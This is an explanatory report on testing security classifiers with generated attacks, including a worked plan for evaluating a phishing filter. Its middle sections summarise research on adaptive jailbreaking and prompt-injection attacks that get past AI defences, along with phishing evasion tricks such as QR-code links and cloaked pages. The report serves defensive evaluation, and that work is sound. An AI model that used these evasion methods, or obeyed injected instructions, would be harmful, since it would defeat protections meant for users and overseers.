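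Rullo's own test avoids part of this problem. The detector retrained with Phantomware caught 1,886 of 1,961 evasive programs (96%), although its training included none of the 11 attacks that produced them. But those attacks had tuned the programs to fool the original MalConv, and many of the programs probably lay just past its old decision boundary, where a small shift in the boundary would catch them. Rullo concludes that the method neutralises adaptive attackers, but testing that would require running the attacks again on the retrained detector.

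A stricter test of adversarial training would be to train the classifier on ten of the 11 available attacks and test it on the remaining one, repeating this until each attack had been left out once. The attack left out should also be a different kind from the others, since most of the deepfake detectors that Leotta and colleagues retrained performed much better on fakes from new generators than on a different kind of fake.

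## How should generated tests be combined with other evidence?

When developers change a classifier, an adaptive attacker looks for whatever the new version misses, but a fixed set of generated attacks doesn't change. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested two defences for AI models against two adaptive jailbreaking programs. One defence that had stopped almost every attempt by a fixed attack let through roughly one in three once the attacker adapted.

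*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Defences that did well against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. That figure comes from 40 cases that the researchers had selected as vulnerable, so the rate over all cases is probably lower. Image classifiers had the same problem earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks that got past seven of nine defences from one conference. Those seven had made the gradient useless to standard attacks without removing the classifiers' errors.

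Testers also can't count on a generator to invent attacks unlike those it learned from. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues) examines emails that had passed every filter at five companies. Some carried their link in a QR code, so that the victim would open it on a personal phone, outside the company's defences. Attackers had also found a bug that stopped filters from extracting the address from the code. Other emails led to websites that show automated scanners a harmless page. A language model that only rewrites the text of old emails will produce neither trick.

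The classifier is also one part of a system. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes Facebook's spam defences as four layers, which look for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, unusual activity and, last, forbidden content. In live use, an earlier layer may stop a post that fools the content classifier in a test. But the rest of the system can also fail when the classifier is right, as with the software error that released up to 128 tokens after Anthropic's filter had flagged an answer.

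### What do real attackers do?

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial detector of phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages that imitated the most commonly targeted sites. The researchers went through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. Most of the tricks were simple. Of the 100 pages, 25 showed the company's name in an unusual style, 23 had a blurry logo, and 16 had no company name.

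Apruzzese and colleagues show that simple tricks, which don't require a gradient, can confuse a commercial detector. Their study is weaker evidence that nobody uses more sophisticated ones. They acknowledge that they can't tell from a page how its maker arrived at it. Their method also left out the most successful evasions, since a page that the detector confidently passed as harmless would not be among the 9,174 they studied.

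They also analysed a 2021 contest in which entrants altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team that used 320 queries had two people and made its last submission on day 42, while the team that used 608 was one person who finished on day 12. The team that used 9,982 probably automated most of its work. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of the effort an attack takes.

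Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malicious files with some connection to AI. According to its report *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), only 12 appeared on customers' production machines, and seven of those were versions of FunkSec, ransomware probably written with the help of a language model. Most of the other files were demonstrations, files from security tests, or ordinary malware that used the name of an AI product.

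The 12 files make up 3% of the collection, but that isn't the share of attacks that involve AI, since one of them, a fake recipe app, reached more than 50 organisations. The data from customers' machines ends in June 2025. Unit 42 identified files by their hash, a fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. If an attacker had a language model rewrite the malware for each victim, the new copies would not match any of the 405 files. Palo Alto Networks says that products it sells blocked every sample that reached a customer.

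The finding shows that public malware collections are a poor guide to what attackers use. Many of the demonstration files target the machine they run on and keep detailed debugging logs, which no real attacker would want. A generator trained on such files may copy these features, and a detector tested on its output may score well by recognising them.

Some researchers conclude that gradient-based tests have little practical value. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients against network intrusion detectors. But *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker could follow a similar strategy without gradients by making random changes and keeping the best ones. This argument seems right when the attacker can see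 scores or try many versions, but it is less convincing for a system that gives outsiders almost no feedback.

Attackers' tools also change. In 2022 the head of AI at the security company Sophos said that building a tool to produce varied attacks with no obvious watermarks took more resources than the optimisation did. Language models may have made such tools much easier to build. In November 2026, three months after its malware analysis, Unit 42 reported that attackers were using autonomous AI against semiconductor, defence and civil-society targets.

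Even a rare attack can justify a defence if it does enough damage. Suppose a company expects an attack once every ten years, at a cost of $20 million. The expected loss is $2 million a year, so a defence that costs $200,000 a year is worthwhile if it stops more than a tenth of such attacks. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that many threats don't justify a robust model, because the attack is unlikely or a cheaper defence exists outside the model, but also identifies cases where a robust model is necessary.

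### Errors that generated data can make worse

Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 security papers for ten common errors and found at least three in every paper. Sampling bias, where the data doesn't represent the real problem, affected 90% of the papers at least partly. They suggest synthetic data as one remedy but also list it among the causes.

Data snooping, in which a classifier learns from information it wouldn't have in practice, affected 73% of the papers reviewed. Generated data makes this error easy to overlook. If developers train a generator on their whole collection and split the collection afterwards, the generated training examples carry information from the test set. Dates can cause the same problem. A language model released in 2026 may have read about the attacks of 2025, which would give a classifier trained on its emails an unfair advantage in a test on real attacks from 2025,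 even if all the seed emails are from 2024.

Arp and colleagues also found a shortcut in a collection of program code for training vulnerability detectors. Certain buffer sizes seemed to occur in only one class, and a simple linear classifier did better than the neural network designed for the task. Testers can run a similar check on generated emails by training a classifier on the word counts of half of them. If it sorts the other half almost perfectly, the set probably contains a shortcut or is too easy.

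They also warn that removing every example with an uncertain label makes the test easier than live use. An email that is clearly no longer an attack should lose its phishing label, but one on which analysts disagree should stay in the results, perhaps in a separate row.

In more than half of the papers, the threat model (the description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do) was also inadequate. Arp and colleagues recommend assuming an adaptive attacker in most cases, with full knowledge of the system where possible. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that assumption for research but think companies can reasonably put common threats first. Testing against likely attackers first makes sense for a company with limited time. A test that gives the attacker full knowledge is still useful because it shows how much the filter's safety depends on keeping its design secret.

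### Official guidance and law

The main official guidance in the United States is NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It also explains that the damage can depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model, and describes the limits of common defences.

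A tester can use these categories to write a threat model and to check for omissions. The categories can't determine whether a classifier passes, because the taxonomy doesn't recommend an acceptable level of risk. Using the taxonomy is also voluntary. As of December 2026, the March 2025 edition is still current, and Vassilev and colleagues have one listed error left to correct.

The European Union's AI Act requires robustness by law only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or lending. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against adversarial examples and tampering with training data.

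Article 15 of the EU AI Act directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it doesn't prescribe a test or a maximum miss rate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and tries to connect the legal terms with machine-learning research.

The duty doesn't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, which links the delay to the need for technical standards. An ordinary phishing filter is probably not a high-risk system, so its developers mostly have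 to set their own standard.

### A plan for testing a phishing filter

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its phishing filter is ready to replace the old one. The numbers in this plan are invented.

1. Describe the attacker. This one doesn't know how the filter works but can open an account with the same mail provider, send emails to it and see which ones arrive. The budget is 500 emails and 40 hours of an experienced person's time. Following Apruzzese and colleagues, the team states what the attacker knows about every component, including the sender checks and the link scanner. It also fixes the filter's threshold and decides which results would delay the release.
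2. Collect 400 phishing emails and 400 legitimate ones as seeds, all newer than the filter's training data. Take only one from each campaign or mailing, so that near-copies don't count as separate evidence. Include awkward legitimate emails, such as a bank's real request to verify a payment.
3. Have four language models rewrite every seed, with the same instructions and the same rules for links and domains in both classes. The developers used models A, B and C to harden the filter. Model D is the held-out generator.
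4. Have two analysts read 100 phishing and 100 legitimate rewrites from each model, chosen at random, without seeing the filter's verdicts. If more than five in any hundred have lost their label, the analysts read all 400 in that set and correct the counts.
5. Run the filter on all 3,200 rewrites and report the results for each model separately.
6. Run it on recent real mail, both attacks and ordinary messages.
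7. Let human testers and an automated search attack the complete mail system, each with the budget from step 1.

In step 4, the analysts can also note which emails would convince a reader. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people phishing pages that had evaded a real detector. Some pages fooled most participants and others hardly anyone, so the team may want to start with the missed emails that are most convincing. If language models do part of the checking, the team should use more than one and compare their judgments with the analysts'. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) warns that the choice of judge can reverse the conclusion about a defence.

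Suppose the analysts find few changed labels, and step 5 gives these results, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Generator | Phishing missed, out of 400 | Miss rate | Legitimate emails flagged, out of 400 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2.0% (1.0–3.9) | 48 | 12.0% (9.2–15.6) |
| B | 12 | 3.0% (1.7–5.2) | 6 | 1.5% (0.7–3.2) |
| C | 20 | 5.0% (3.3–7.6) | 8 | 2.0% (1.0–3.9) |
| D, held out | 72 | 18.0% (14.5–22.1) | 4 | 1.0% (0.4–2.5) |

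The filter misses the least phishing from model A, but it also flags 12% of the legitimate emails that A generated. It has probably learned to recognise A's style, which a test with phishing alone would not have revealed. The average miss rate over the four models is 7%, but the 18% for D is more relevant against an adaptive attacker. The filter may miss even more phishing from a model that was not tested. The intervals account for chance in the choice of seeds but not for differences between generators.

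For step 6, the team takes 200 phishing emails that staff reported last month, and the new filter lets 110 (55%) through. That isn't its miss rate for live attacks, because all 200 emails had already got past the old filter. The team should also replay a random sample of the attacks that the old filter blocked, in case the new filter misses some of them.

The reported emails also show whether the seeds cover the right kinds of attack. Boulila and colleagues examined 5,181 malicious emails that staff had reported over ten months of 2024. About half contained no link or other web content, and most of these were fraud attempts that began by getting the recipient to reply, for example about an unpaid bill. Only 30% led to a working page with a fake login form. If the company's own reports look similar and all its seeds are login emails, the generated test omits the roughly half of reported attacks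 that have no web content. Staff reports still leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

Ordinary mail is mainly useful for measuring false alarms, because it contains few attacks. The five companies receive over 60 million emails a month and deliver 83% of them. Staff report about 500 delivered emails that analysts confirm as malicious, or roughly one in 100,000. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a new filter would wrongly flag about 50,000 of these companies' delivered emails every month.

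The results of step 7 shouldn't go into the table, because a search for errors doesn't measure an error rate. The team could instead report that the testers got six emails through in 40 hours, the first after nine hours, and describe how they did it. If three of the six got through because the link scanner doesn't read QR codes, retraining the classifier on more text won't help. If the developers then use D's emails to harden the classifier, D is no longer held out and the next round needs a new model.

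### Storing and releasing the test data

A good test set for a security classifier is also a collection of attacks that work. Chen and colleagues withheld their phishing emails for this reason. Apruzzese and colleagues shared their 100 evasive phishing pages only as screenshots, which are on the website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* with a checksum for confirming that the archive is unchanged. A criminal can't use a screenshot as a working login page. Other researchers can still check how the pages look and run image-based detectors on them, but they can't test detectors that read a page's code.

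For the phishing filter, the company could publish its prompts, the results for each seed and a few harmless excerpts, and give the full emails only to researchers who agree to conditions. Links in the test emails should lead to sites that the company controls, so that a message sent by mistake does no harm. Since these sites have no history for the filter to look up, the team should test the link scanner separately.

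Malicious programs need more careful handling than emails. Testers should keep working malware encrypted, run it only on isolated machines and record who has access. Boulila and colleagues didn't let their analysis system run the Windows script files that some emails led to, and they checked the machine's security logs afterwards to confirm that nothing had infected it. For chemical or biological weapons, the correct answers are dangerous even as text, so testers should probably store as few as possible and share only scores.

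Testers should also be careful about uploading generated malware to a public scanning service, because other people may mistake it for a real attack or train detectors on it. Unit 42 found many files from security tests in these services' collections. Similarly, developers can train on a test set once it is published. The company could keep part of its set private for testing later versions of the filter, and put an identifying string in the published part so that developers can recognize that part and exclude it from their training data.
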